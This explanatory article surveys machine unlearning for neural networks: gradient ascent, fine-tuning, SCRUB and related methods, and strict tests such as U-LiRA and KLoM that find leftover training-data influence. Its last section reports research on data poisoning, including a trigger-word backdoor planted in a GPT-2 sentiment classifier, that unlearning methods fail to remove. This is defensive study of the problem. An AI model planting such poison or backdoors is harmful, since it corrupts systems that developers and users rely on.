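# Why gradient ascent and fine-tuning often fail to remove training data from neural networks

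## What does it mean to unlearn a forget set, and how do the standard methods try?

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The chosen examples form the forget set, and the rest of the training data forms the retain set. Success means matching the retrained model, which is the model that the same training procedure would have produced from the retain set alone.

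CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, birds and cats, and researchers use its 50,000 training images to test image classifiers. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, trained neural networks on CIFAR-10 and then tried to make them unlearn several forget sets, one of which was 100 images picked at random. The remaining 49,900 images were the retain set. A sure way to remove every trace of the 100 images is to discard the classifier and train a new one on the retain set. For a network of this size, that takes 24 passes over the data, which is manageable. Retraining a large language model is rarely an option. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, and a developer may have to retrain repeatedly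 because deletion requests arrive at different times.

The retrained model can still classify many of the 100 images correctly because it has learned about cats from thousands of others. If it labels 90% of new images correctly, it should get about 90 of the 100 right, since they were chosen at random and are new to it. A method that makes the classifier fail on all 100 therefore doesn't match retraining. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, point out that the right amount of error depends on the purpose. Someone removing biased or outdated labels may want the highest error possible. Someone honouring a deletion request wants error only as high as retraining would give, because an unusually bad score on an image can reveal that it was deleted.

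### From deletion rights to a definition

The term "machine unlearning" comes from *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang (2015). Their first concern was privacy. The European Union's highest court had recognised a "right to be forgotten", and Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling by October 2014, but deleting a record from a database doesn't change models that have already learned from it. They were also concerned about attackers who slip bad examples into a detector's training data, and about unwanted recommendations. A member of their laboratory lent a laptop to a friend who looked up the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the laptop's owner kept getting news about the show even after deleting the search.

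Their remedy suits learning algorithms that depend on the data only through a few sums. To forget an example, the operator subtracts its terms from the saved sums and recomputes the model. Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, took over a day to retrain and less than a second to update this way. Deep networks do not depend on their data through such sums. According to *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024), one obstacle is that every update to a network depends on the updates before it, so the contribution of one image is not stored in one place where it could be subtracted.

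Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) wrote *Making AI Forget You* after one of them received an email from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted researchers to use their data, but researchers had already trained thousands of classifiers on the collection. Retraining always works, so Ginart and colleagues treated the problem as purely computational and asked whether a faster method could give the same result. They were the first to define "the same result" for learning algorithms that involve chance.

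### A distribution of models as the target

Training a neural network is random in at least two ways. The weights, the network's adjustable numbers, start at random values, and the training images are presented in random order, a small batch at a time. Two runs on the same 49,900 images therefore end at different weights. These weights can be far apart even when the two networks behave identically because, as Hayes and colleagues note, reordering a network's internal units changes its weights but not the function it computes. The target for unlearning is therefore a distribution of retrained models, with one draw for each training run, rather than a single model.

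Write A for the training procedure, U for the unlearning procedure, D for the full training set, and F and R for the forget and retain sets. Exact unlearning requires that, for every choice of F,

U(A(D), F) has the same distribution as A(R).

Retraining meets this trivially, as does SISA, which splits the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions. Deleting examples then requires retraining only the models whose shards held them. The saving shrinks quickly when the deleted examples are scattered across shards. If the 50,000 images are split into 20 shards and 100 random ones must be deleted, there is a nearly nine in ten chance that every shard loses at least one and all 20 models need retraining. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which lowers accuracy when data are scarce.

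Most work on deep networks settles for an approximation. The usual formal version is (ε, δ)-unlearning, which Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, built on differential privacy, a theory of how much the output of a computation may reveal about any one person's data. In the simple form that Georgiev and colleagues use, two inequalities must hold for every forget set and for every set O of possible models:

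Pr[U(A(D), F) is in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) is in O] + δ

Pr[A(R) is in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F) is in O] + δ

These inequalities mean that any property of the final model is about as likely after unlearning as after retraining. The first rules out properties that unlearning produces too often, and the second rules out those it produces too rarely. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, while δ adds a little slack, which matters mostly for rare events. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, a property that 20 per cent of retrained models have must appear in roughly 18 to 22 per cent of unlearned ones. Setting ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning. For the person who asked for the deletion, the definition guarantees that someone who inspects the unlearned model can infer scarcely more about the deleted images than from a model trained without them. Neel and colleagues' own definition covers a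 whole stream of additions and deletions, and it compares the models that the operator publishes, which may be noisy copies of private ones.

These definitions apply to a procedure, not to a single set of weights. Kurmanji and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Anvith Thudi and co-workers that training on two data sets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights. A model's final weights therefore don't prove which data it was trained on.

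What counts as retraining is also somewhat flexible. In *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) accept as a target any model that could be produced by a training procedure confined to the retain set. By this standard, a network with freshly randomised weights has unlearned perfectly, because it holds no information about any data. Such a network is useless, so papers on unlearning also require that accuracy stay close to the original model's and that unlearning take less computation than retraining.

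### Loss surfaces

The standard methods all take gradient steps, and what these steps can achieve depends on the shape of the loss surface. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model's predictions fit a set of examples. Each possible setting of the weights has its own loss, and the loss surface is a landscape whose height at each point is that loss. Gradient descent repeatedly measures the slope at the current point and moves the weights a short way downhill.

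A convex surface is a valley without humps: a straight line between two points on it never passes below the surface, though the valley floor may be flat. A strongly convex surface is a bowl. It curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so it has exactly one lowest point. In the definition that Neel and colleagues use, a function h is m-strongly convex if, for any two weight settings θ₁ and θ₂ and any t between 0 and 1,

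h(tθ₁ + (1 − t)θ₂) ≤ t h(θ₁) + (1 − t) h(θ₂) − (m/2) t(1 − t) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

The last term sets the minimum distance the surface sags below the straight line, and m = 0 gives ordinary convexity. Deep networks have non-convex surfaces with many valleys, so where a descent ends depends on where it starts.

Neural networks are also usually overparameterised, which means that they have more weights than they need to fit their training data. Many different settings of the weights therefore fit the data equally well. Georgiev and colleagues study a toy example with 400 weights and 100 training points. Fitting those points exactly means solving 100 equations in 400 unknowns, which has infinitely many solutions unless a penalty on large weights is added to single one out. Real networks have far more weights per training example. Cadet and colleagues, for instance, benchmark networks of about 11 million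 weights on a CIFAR-10 training set of 42,500 images.

When the loss is convex with a single minimum, the retrained model is the minimum of the loss on the retain set, and gradient descent provably approaches it. For deep networks, the case for the methods below rests on intuition.

### The three update rules

Let θ₀ be the original model's weights, and let L(θ; R) and L(θ; F) be the average loss on the retain set and on the forget set. The gradient ∇ points in the direction of steepest increase, and the learning rate η scales the length of each step. In practice, a step usually uses a small batch of examples instead of the whole set.

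Fine-tuning on retained data continues ordinary training with the forget set left out:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; R)

A network that continues training without some of its earlier examples loses what it had learned from them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is usually a defect in machine learning. Goel and colleagues propose using it for unlearning.

Gradient ascent works on the forget set instead, and flips the sign:

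θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η ∇L(θₜ; F)

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget-set images, which should undo the training that lowered it. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) describes this as "arguably the most popular heuristic for machine unlearning", and many papers call it NegGrad, for "negative gradient". It also takes very little compute. In the CIFAR-10 case, one pass of ascent processes 100 images, compared with 49,900 for one pass of fine-tuning.

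The two rules have more in common than they seem to. Suppose that the original model sits exactly at a minimum of the loss on all 50,000 images. The gradient of the total loss is then zero, so

49,900 ∇L(θ₀; R) + 100 ∇L(θ₀; F) = 0

and the downhill direction for the retain set is the uphill direction for the forget set. A first full step of fine-tuning and a first full step of ascent would point the same way, and at equal learning rates the ascent step would be 499 times as long. From the second step on, the two paths can part.

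Ascent alone contains nothing that protects the model's accuracy on the other 49,900 images. Descent-ascent adds that protection by mixing the two gradients:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η [β ∇L(θₜ; R) − (1 − β) ∇L(θₜ; F)]

The weight β lies between 0 and 1. According to *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023), setting β to 1 gives fine-tuning and setting it to 0 gives pure gradient ascent.

None of these rules specifies when to stop, so the engineer has to choose the number of steps as well as η. Georgiev and colleagues tried between one and ten passes for both ascent and fine-tuning, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01.

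### Variants

NegGrad+ is descent-ascent with a carefully tuned balance between the two terms. Kurmanji and colleagues introduced it as a stronger baseline than pure ascent, and some later papers call it NG+.

The same researchers' main proposal, SCRUB, is a more elaborate relative. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares the predictions of the changing model with those of the copy. For an image x, let d(x) be the KL divergence between the two sets of predicted class probabilities, a measure of mismatch that is zero when they agree. SCRUB then looks for weights that minimise

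α · (average of d over R) + γ · L(θ; R) − (average of d over F)

where α and γ are constants that the user sets. The first two terms hold the model close to its old predictions, and to the correct labels, on the retain set. The third pushes it away from its old predictions on the forget set. Because these aims interfere, the loss tends to oscillate when a single step pursues them all, so SCRUB alternates a pass of pushing away on the forget set with a pass of repair on the retain set, and finishes with extra repair passes.

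An optional addition, SCRUB+R, corrects forget-set error that is too high. It saves a copy of the model after every pass. At the end, it measures the final model's error on held-out images of the same kind as the forget set, then restores the saved copy whose forget-set error is closest to that figure.

Instead of using gradient ascent, random relabelling gives each forget-set image a random label and trains the network for a few more updates, in the hope of overwriting what it learned about those images. Kurmanji and colleagues attribute this version to Laura Graves and co-workers (2021). The variant in Cadet and colleagues' benchmark, successive random labels, trains on the retain set at the same time and draws new labels for the forget set on every pass, so that the network has no fixed wrong answer to learn.

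The last two variants, both from Goel and colleagues, change only the last k layers of a network. In a deep image network, the early layers pick up generic features such as edges and take the most computation to train, while the later ones carry more information specific to the data set. CF-k ("catastrophically forgetting the last k layers") freezes the earlier layers and fine-tunes the last k on the retain set. EU-k ("exact-unlearning the last k layers") freezes the same layers but retrains the last k from scratch. (Some later papers, including Kurmanji and colleagues', use k for the number of frozen layers instead.) Both methods take more computation as k grows, and when k covers the whole network, CF-k becomes ordinary fine-tuning and EU-k becomes full retraining. On a small five-class version of CIFAR-10, with a 20-layer network and k = 10, CF-k took 5.2 seconds and EU-k took 10.8, compared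 with 12.3 for full retraining.

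## How is leftover influence measured, and how much do strict tests find?

A retrained model can score anywhere between 0% and more than 90% on the forget set, depending on which images are in it. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), in *MUBox*, worked with CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. Their original model classified every training image correctly. They retrained it from scratch without each of five forget sets, then tested each retrained model on the images it had missed:

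| Forget set | Retrained model's accuracy on it |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 aeroplanes | 0% |
| 1,000 of the 5,000 aeroplanes | 93.4% |
| 1,000 random images from all classes | 90.1% |
| The 1,000 images with the lowest loss in the original model | 93.1% |
| 1,000 images with the highest loss in the original model | 67.3% |

A network trained without any aeroplanes gets every aeroplane wrong, while one trained on 4,000 of them correctly classifies most of the 1,000 left out. An accuracy near zero is therefore correct in the first row but a sign of damage in all the others. In Li and colleagues' results, selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set, seems to have removed the whole aeroplane class instead of just 1,000 pictures. It cut accuracy on those pictures to 0% and accuracy on the retain set to 91.3%, close to what a network would score if it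 got all 4,000 remaining aeroplanes wrong and everything else right.

On a random forget set, the retrained model should do about as well as on new images. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, put a bound on the chance of a large gap. If a is the retrained model's accuracy on new images from the same source, and a_F its accuracy on a forget set of |F| images, then

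Pr(|a − a_F| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2 |F| t²)

With 1,000 images, the probability of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most 1.4%. (The gap for Li and colleagues' random set was 2.8 points.) With 100 images, the upper bound on that probability is above 100%, so it is uninformative.

The distance between the unlearned and retrained weights is not a useful measure of leftover influence. For the 1,000 aeroplanes, Li and colleagues got the same normalised distance, 0.0208, for three methods with very different effects. Selective synaptic dampening wiped out the class, projected gradient unlearning came within 1.6 points of the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set, and a second-order method left the network still classifying all 1,000 images correctly.

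Matching the forget-set accuracy of a network retrained without that data is still weak evidence that the data's influence is gone. Two networks can each classify 90% of the forget set correctly but get different images right, or make their predictions with very different confidence. Stricter tests therefore measure the network's outputs on each image.

### One threshold for every image

A membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour on an example to guess whether the example was in its training data. Networks usually have a lower loss on images they trained on, so the simplest attack classifies every image with a loss below a set threshold as a training image. To test unlearning, a researcher mixes forget-set images with an equal number of images that the network never trained on. If the attack can't separate the two groups, its accuracy is 50%.

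Kurmanji and colleagues' version fits a simple classifier to the losses of half the images and tests it on the other half. Other versions use the network's confidence instead of the loss, or the entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly the network spreads probability over the classes. Hayes and colleagues call all of these population attacks because they apply one rule to the whole population of images.

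Using a single loss threshold for every image is a problem because images differ in difficulty. Suppose networks that never trained on a clear photograph of a dog have a loss of about 0.05 on it, while networks that never trained on a photograph of a dog half hidden behind a sofa have a loss of about 3 on that one. If unlearning leaves both losses at 0.8, the first is far too high and the second far too low, so someone who knew what to expect for each image could tell that something had happened to both. A single threshold misses both because 0.8 is an unremarkable loss for a photograph in general.

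An experiment by Cadet and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, shows how much these attacks depend on the image itself rather than on whether the network trained on it. They ran a population attack on ten networks that had never trained on the forget set. The attack called 10% of the images forget-set members all ten times, compared with about 0.1% if its guesses were coin tosses. These are probably easy images, which have a low loss in any decent network.

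Different population attacks can also give conflicting results. Li and colleagues tried several on Bad Teacher, a method that trains the network to imitate a randomly initialised one on the forget set. After it had unlearned the 1,000 aeroplanes, an attack based only on whether the answers were correct labelled 0.4% of them "unseen", while one based on confidence labelled 100% "unseen". The retrained model, which hadn't seen the images, scored 6.6% and 13.7% on these two attacks. Bad Teacher's score was therefore too low on the first attack and too high on the second, although many papers treat a higher figure as better unlearning.

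### U-LiRA

U-LiRA tests each image separately. Hayes and colleagues adapted it from LiRA, an earlier membership attack by Nicholas Carlini and co-workers.

1. The tester draws a training set that includes the image, trains a network on it and applies the unlearning method to the image. The tester then records p, the probability that the network gives to the correct class, on the scale φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). This scale spreads out values near 0 and 1.
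2. The tester trains another network on the same data without the image and records the same number.
3. After many repetitions, the tester fits a bell curve to each collection of numbers. The curve N(μ, σ²) describes networks that unlearned the image, and N(μ′, σ′²) describes networks that never saw it.
4. The tester reads the number o from the network under examination and computes

p_member = N(o; μ, σ²) / [N(o; μ, σ²) + N(o; μ′, σ′²)]

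If the result is above one half, the tester guesses that the network once trained on the image.

Suppose the curve for unlearning is centred at 4, the curve for never having seen the image is centred at 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 3.5 then gives a membership probability of 0.73. If unlearning worked perfectly, the two curves would coincide and every reading would give a probability of one half. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, when the curves are accurate, no other test on the same reading identifies more members at the same rate of false alarms.

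Training hundreds of networks for each image would take far too much computation, so Hayes and colleagues reused the same networks for many images. They trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set. From each network they unlearned 40 different forget sets, each containing 200 random images of one class, which gave 10,240 unlearned networks for each method. They used half of these to fit the curves, with 128 networks for each side of each image's test, and attacked the other half.

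Before any unlearning, both U-LiRA and the best population attack guessed membership correctly more than 78% of the time. The two most successful unlearning methods were SCRUB and a variant of fine-tuning that penalises large weights so that many of them shrink towards zero. After either method, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks close to safe. But U-LiRA's advantage over coin tossing was two to three times as large. If the population attack were right 54% of the time, for example, U-LiRA would be right 58% to 62% of the time.

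If anything, the comparison favors the weak tests. Hayes and colleagues chose the strongest population attack they could find and trained it on outputs from the network under attack, an advantage that U-LiRA didn't have. The population attack ranked the methods in a similar order, so it can still help to choose between them, but it is a poor guide to how much protection the chosen method gives.

The effect also varied between images, which the averages don't show. CF-k, which fine-tunes only the last layers, barely changed the risk for most of the forget set. The other methods lowered it for most images, but every method left some images easier to identify than before.

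### Side effects on people who asked for nothing

Hayes and colleagues then applied U-LiRA to the retain set. After NegGrad+, the tuned form of descent-ascent, the attack did better than before on nearly 70% of the retained images examined. After SCRUB and the weight-penalising method, it did better on more than half. The likely cause is the repair step, which trains the network further on the retain set and can lead it to memorise more of that data. The percentages count every image whose estimated risk rose, however slightly, so they don't measure how much any one person was harmed. Still, a deletion request from one person can make other people's data easier to detect, and papers on unlearning rarely check for this.

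### A language model

The same researchers ran a smaller test on PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary question-and-answer examples and 300 examples of their own. A hundred of these were random strings of characters, a hundred contained invented private facts such as someone's salary, and a hundred gave false or hostile answers to harmless questions. The model memorized all 300. The researchers then tried to make it unlearn one group at a time, using ten passes of either gradient ascent or fine-tuning on retained data.

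Neither method succeeded on any of the groups. With fine-tuning, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher on the private facts and the false answers, while the population attack again made the unlearning look much better than it was. The random strings became hard to detect after two passes and then easy again, so success there depended on stopping at the right moment. The curves are based on only ten models per side, so the exact percentages are rough, but 80% is still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

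### Stronger attacks than U-LiRA

U-LiRA can miss leftover influence because it assumes that the readings follow bell curves. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the readings from unlearned networks formed two separate humps, but had nearly the same average and spread as the readings from networks that had never seen the image. U-LiRA was right 58% of the time, while a test that followed the actual shape of the data was right nearly 80% of the time. For one real CIFAR-10 image, U-LiRA's accuracy was 50.1% and the more flexible test's was 55.6%. U-LiRA's accuracy is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

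Another weakness is the choice of images. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that random forget sets consist mostly of images that were never at much privacy risk, because a network hardly needs to memorise a typical photo of a cat. Their test, RULI, also works image by image, but it targets images that networks memorise strongly. The attacker can query only the final unlearned model, but knows how the operator carried out the training and unlearning and can train similar models to practise on.

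RULI also separates two questions that U-LiRA treats as nearly the same. The privacy question is whether an outsider can tell an unlearned example from one the model never trained on. The efficacy question is whether the model's output on the example looks like that of an unlearned model or a retrained one. Only someone who can retrain the model, such as its developer, can answer the efficacy question, because querying the unlearned model doesn't show what a retrained one would output.

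Naderloui and colleagues report how many unlearned examples their attack, RULI, catches while wrongly flagging only 1% of the examples that the model never saw. Random guessing would catch 1%. Against a method built on gradient ascent, RULI caught at least 20% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For sequences of seven words or word fragments from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it caught up to 54%. The researchers targeted examples that were vulnerable, so these rates overstate the risk to an average person. For a deletion law, though, people with unusual records may be the ones who matter, since networks memorise that kind of record.

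### KLoM

Membership attacks end in a guess about each image. Georgiev and colleagues proposed KLoM, short for "KL divergence of margins", to measure the distance to retraining directly. The margin is a number for how strongly a classifier prefers the correct class to the others. Write m_x for a model's margin on image x. In the notation of the definition of exact unlearning,

KLoM(x) = KL( m_x(A(R)) ‖ m_x(U(A(D), F)) )

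The first term is the distribution of margins that retrained models give to the image, and the second is the distribution that unlearned models give. Like (ε, δ)-unlearning, the formula compares two distributions of models. However, it uses the models' outputs instead of their weights, because outputs are easier to compare, and it uses a single distance instead of two inequalities.

To estimate it, Georgiev and colleagues train 100 models on the retain set alone. They train another 100 on all the data and unlearn the forget set from each. Every image then has 100 retrained margins and 100 unlearned ones. They sort each group into 20 bins and compute

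KLoM(x) ≈ Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of retrained margins in bin i and qᵢ is the share of unlearned ones. Suppose that the retrained margins fall into three bins in shares of 20%, 50% and 30%, and the unlearned ones in shares of 10%, 50% and 40%. The score is then about 0.05. When a bin contains margins from one group only, they give the other group a tiny share of 0.00001 to avoid dividing by zero, so scores can't rise much above 12. They compute the score for images in the forget set, the retain set and a validation set of new images. For each set they report the average and the 95th percentile, the level that only the worst 5% of images exceed.

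KLoM detects a failure that U-LiRA misses. Suppose an unlearning method ruins every network so that its margin is 7 on every image. When the U-LiRA tester examines a network that unlearned a certain image, the margin of 7 fits the curve for unlearning, and the tester correctly guesses "member". A network that never trained on the image has also been through unlearning, of other images, so its margin is also 7 and the tester wrongly makes the same guess. The tester is right half the time, which counts as perfect unlearning. A network that guesses classes at random passes in the same way. KLoM gives such networks a very poor score because it compares them with working retrained models, whose margins are very different.

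This also happens in practice. Georgiev and colleagues raised the learning rate of gradient ascent beyond its best value, which brought U-LiRA's accuracy down to almost exactly 50% but also caused a 20% drop in the model's validation accuracy. Readers therefore need to see the model's accuracy beside any U-LiRA result.

KLoM needs 100 retrained models for each forget set, so it suits research on small networks but not a company's daily deletions. Its result also depends somewhat on how the researcher chooses the bins. But it needs about 100 unlearning runs, compared with about 2,000 for U-LiRA, and it doesn't require model outputs to follow a bell curve.

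It can also show when a data set is too easy to be a fair test. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared original and retrained models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with many near-duplicates. With 10% of the training data in the forget set, the 95th-percentile score was 1.79 on the forget set and 1.71 on the validation set. Retraining changed the model's behavior on the forgotten digits only slightly more than on the validation digits, so a method that did nothing would seem to succeed.

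### Ascent, fine-tuning and SCRUB under KLoM

Georgiev and colleagues tested nine forget sets from CIFAR-10 on a nine-layer network. Three were random. They chose the other six using a matrix that records how strongly each training image influences the network's predictions on each image. They computed the matrix's principal components, which are its main patterns of influence, and picked the images that followed the first or second pattern most closely. In the sets of 500, half the images came from each end of the pattern. Real deletion requests may resemble these six sets more than random ones, for example when a single user has uploaded many similar photographs.

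The study compared gradient ascent, fine-tuning on retained data and SCRUB with leaving the original model unchanged. The three methods often scored worse than doing nothing when the forget, retain and validation sets were considered together. Fine-tuning did very well on the retain and validation sets but left the network's behaviour on the forget set "relatively unchanged". The table gives each method's accuracy, in per cent, at the settings that brought results on the worst-scoring forget-set images closest to those of a retrained model.

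| Forget set | Gradient ascent | Fine-tuning | SCRUB | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random images | 88.3 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 88.5 |
| 100 random images | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| 500 random images | 88.3 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| 10 images, first pattern | 87.9 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 88.5 |
| 100 images, first pattern | 88.1 | 88.5 | 82.0 | 88.5 |
| 500 images, first pattern | 84.2 | 88.5 | 85.7 | 88.4 |
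| 10 images, second pattern | 88.0 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 88.5 |
| 100 images, second pattern | 88.3 | 88.5 | 81.6 | 88.4 |
| 500 images, second pattern | 10.9 | 88.5 | 85.4 | 88.5 |

All the methods look harmless on random images. On the last set, gradient ascent reduced the network's accuracy to little better than guessing among ten classes, and SCRUB lost six or seven points on both pattern-based sets of 100. Accuracy is a poor measure of unlearning, because the fine-tuned networks almost matched the retrained model's accuracy but kept most of what they had learned about the forget set.

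Mavrothalassitis and colleagues repeated this kind of test with many settings of gradient ascent and of a descent-ascent method that takes its ascent steps first in every pass. In most runs, the network either hardly changed or broke. For influential images that followed the first pattern, no run showed any sign of unlearning. For random images, some ascent runs brought the network's behavior on the forget set closer to that of a retrained network, but significantly damaged its behavior on other data.

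With only ten random images to forget, some ascent runs worked without harming the network, but the researchers could identify those runs only by comparing them with 100 retrained models. An operator who wants to avoid retraining wouldn't have those models to help choose the best of dozens of settings. For one set of images that followed the second pattern, some descent-ascent runs also improved results on the forget set and left the rest intact. These runs took about 25% as much computation as retraining to remove 0.2% of the data, which is a real but modest saving for a method whose main attraction is that it needs less computation.

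### Benchmarks and the methods that did best

The most favourable results come from Cadet and colleagues, who compared 18 methods on nine combinations of five image data sets and two kinds of network. The forget set was always a random 10% of the training data. They tried 300 settings for each method in each combination, then ran the best setting on ten original models trained from different random weights.

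Each method received two scores. The first adds up the relative gaps between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets. The second measures how close a population attack comes to random guessing. For each combination, the methods were sorted into best, middle and worst groups. The table shows how many times out of nine some of the methods landed in the best group.

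| Method | Close to retrained accuracy | Resistant to the population attack |
|---|---|---|
| Masked Small Gradients | 8 | 9 |
| Convolution Transpose | 7 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 8 | 6 |
| Descent-ascent (NegGrad+) | 5 | 5 |
| SCRUB | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 |

Masked Small Gradients adds up descent gradients from the retain set and ascent gradients from the forget set. It resets the weights whose combined gradients are smallest, then trains on the retain set while limiting changes to the other weights. Convolution Transpose is simpler. It swaps the rows and columns of the small grids of weights that an image network slides across a picture, then trains on the retain set. On average, it ran more than ten times as fast as retraining. Cadet and colleagues also attacked the leading methods with U-LiRA on CIFAR-10, and both of these methods withstood the attack.

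On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the retrained model classified 55% of the forget set and 55% of the test set correctly. Fine-tuning reached 55% and 54%, and Convolution Transpose reached 53% on both. Gradient ascent ran 40 times as fast as retraining, but the resulting network classified only 34% of the retain set correctly. Masked Small Gradients had a perfect score of 50% on the population attack, but its test accuracy fell to 38%, a loss the attack doesn't measure.

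Several features of the design help explain why these results are so much better than those under KLoM. Cadet and colleagues chose each method's settings by comparing its accuracy with the retrained model's, which an operator normally wouldn't know. They used only random forget sets, on which Georgiev and colleagues also saw the least damage. Four of the nine combinations used MNIST or FashionMNIST (a similar collection of clothing pictures), where original and retrained models barely differ. The benchmark does show that careful tuning can make fine-tuning a respectable method for random deletions, but tuning did not do the same for gradient ascent.

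The two new methods, Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose, placed second and fifth in the first unlearning competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, held on Kaggle in 2023. Each entry took as input the original model, the retain and forget sets, and a validation set. Six of the top seven entries damage the network by flipping, resetting, pruning or adding noise to some of its weights, and then repair it by training on the retain set. The winner, Forget-Contrast-Strengthen, instead trains the network to spread its predictions evenly over all classes for the forget set, and then to treat the two sets differently while staying accurate on the retain set. It placed in the middle of Cadet and colleagues' rankings.

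Li and colleagues got far worse results from the same two methods. After the network unlearned 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images, its test accuracy was 65.6% with Convolution Transpose and 84.2% with Masked Small Gradients, compared with 92.9% for the retrained model. Li and colleagues ran all their methods at the originally published settings, without adjusting them to the new data, which probably explains most of the disagreement. If so, the methods work only after a search for good settings, and the computation used in that search should be included when comparing them with retraining.

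Their benchmark covers 23 methods, including full retraining and SISA, and the results depend heavily on the choice of forget set. Deleting a whole class was the easiest task. SCRUB's network misclassified every aeroplane, as it should, and its test accuracy of 83.6% almost matched the retrained model's 84.2%. Several other methods did about as well. In this task, the developer knows in advance that the error on the deleted class should be as high as possible, because a network never trained on aeroplanes should never recognise one.

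The same SCRUB settings had no visible effect on 1,000 random images. The network still classified all of them correctly, compared with 90.1% for the retrained model. No method worked well on the 1,000 images with the lowest loss. On the high-loss images, which a network can fit only by memorising them, SCRUB's network still classified 99.2% correctly, compared with 67.3% for the retrained model. Among the methods that kept their test accuracy, SalUn came closest to the retrained model, at 75.9%. SalUn is a form of random relabelling that concentrates on the weights most relevant to the forget set.

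## What do poisoned data and further training reveal about the traces left behind?

Membership attacks and KLoM measure unlearning by a network's outputs on particular images. But a training image can also affect how the network classifies other images, how its loss responds to changes in a few pixels, and how easily it relearns the image. A method can correct the outputs on the forget set without removing these other effects.

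The definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning also covers these effects. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Unseen Threat* that the guarantee still holds after any further computation on the models. Let T be a procedure applied to a model, such as ten more passes of training. If an unlearning method satisfies the definition, the results of applying T to unlearned and retrained models obey the same two inequalities, with the same ε and δ. A researcher can therefore choose any T, and a large difference in the results means that the method does not satisfy the definition.

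Hsu and colleagues make tiny changes to the forget-set images and run both the unlearned model and the retrained model on the altered versions. Sometimes the unlearned model still classifies an altered image correctly while the retrained model gets it wrong. On CIFAR-10, this happened for more than 7% of the forget set with a change of size 0.03, although some of the disagreements may be ordinary differences between two training runs.

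### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker alters a small part of the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Poison is a useful test of unlearning because, as *Position* (2026) explains, its intended effect isn't memorisation. To pass, a method has to remove what the model learned from the poisoned examples, not just stop the model from reproducing them.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained ResNet-18 networks on the dataset. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights, on poisoned IMDb film reviews to judge whether a review was positive. They then gave every unlearning method the complete list of poisoned examples as its forget set, and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training.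 The complete list is a generous allowance, since a real victim of poisoning may find only some of the bad examples.

The researchers tested eight methods: fine-tuning on retained data, the same fine-tuning with random noise added to each step, gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB, CF-k, EU-k and selective synaptic dampening. They used four kinds of poison. The first lowers the network's accuracy on everything. The second, a targeted poison, makes it misclassify one chosen test image. The third, a backdoor, makes GPT-2 give the attacker's answer whenever a review contains a trigger word. The fourth is random noise, which does no harm and serves only to trace the poisoned data's influence.

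The table shows test accuracy, in per cent, for the poison that lowers accuracy in general. Each method had ten passes over the data.

| Method | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.7 | 69.6 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 87.7 | 86.7 |
| SCRUB | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| CF-k | 71.2 | 63.8 |
| EU-k | 49.9 | 43.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0 | 10.0 |
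| Retrained model | 89.2 | 89.2 |

Fine-tuning did best, recovering 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy. SCRUB also repaired much of the damage, although Pawelczyk and colleagues describe it as failing completely on this poison. CF-k and EU-k, which change only the last three layers here, did worse than no unlearning. EU-k's accuracy was still rising, from 29.3% after two passes to 49.9% after ten, so part of its shortfall is probably due to unfinished retraining. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

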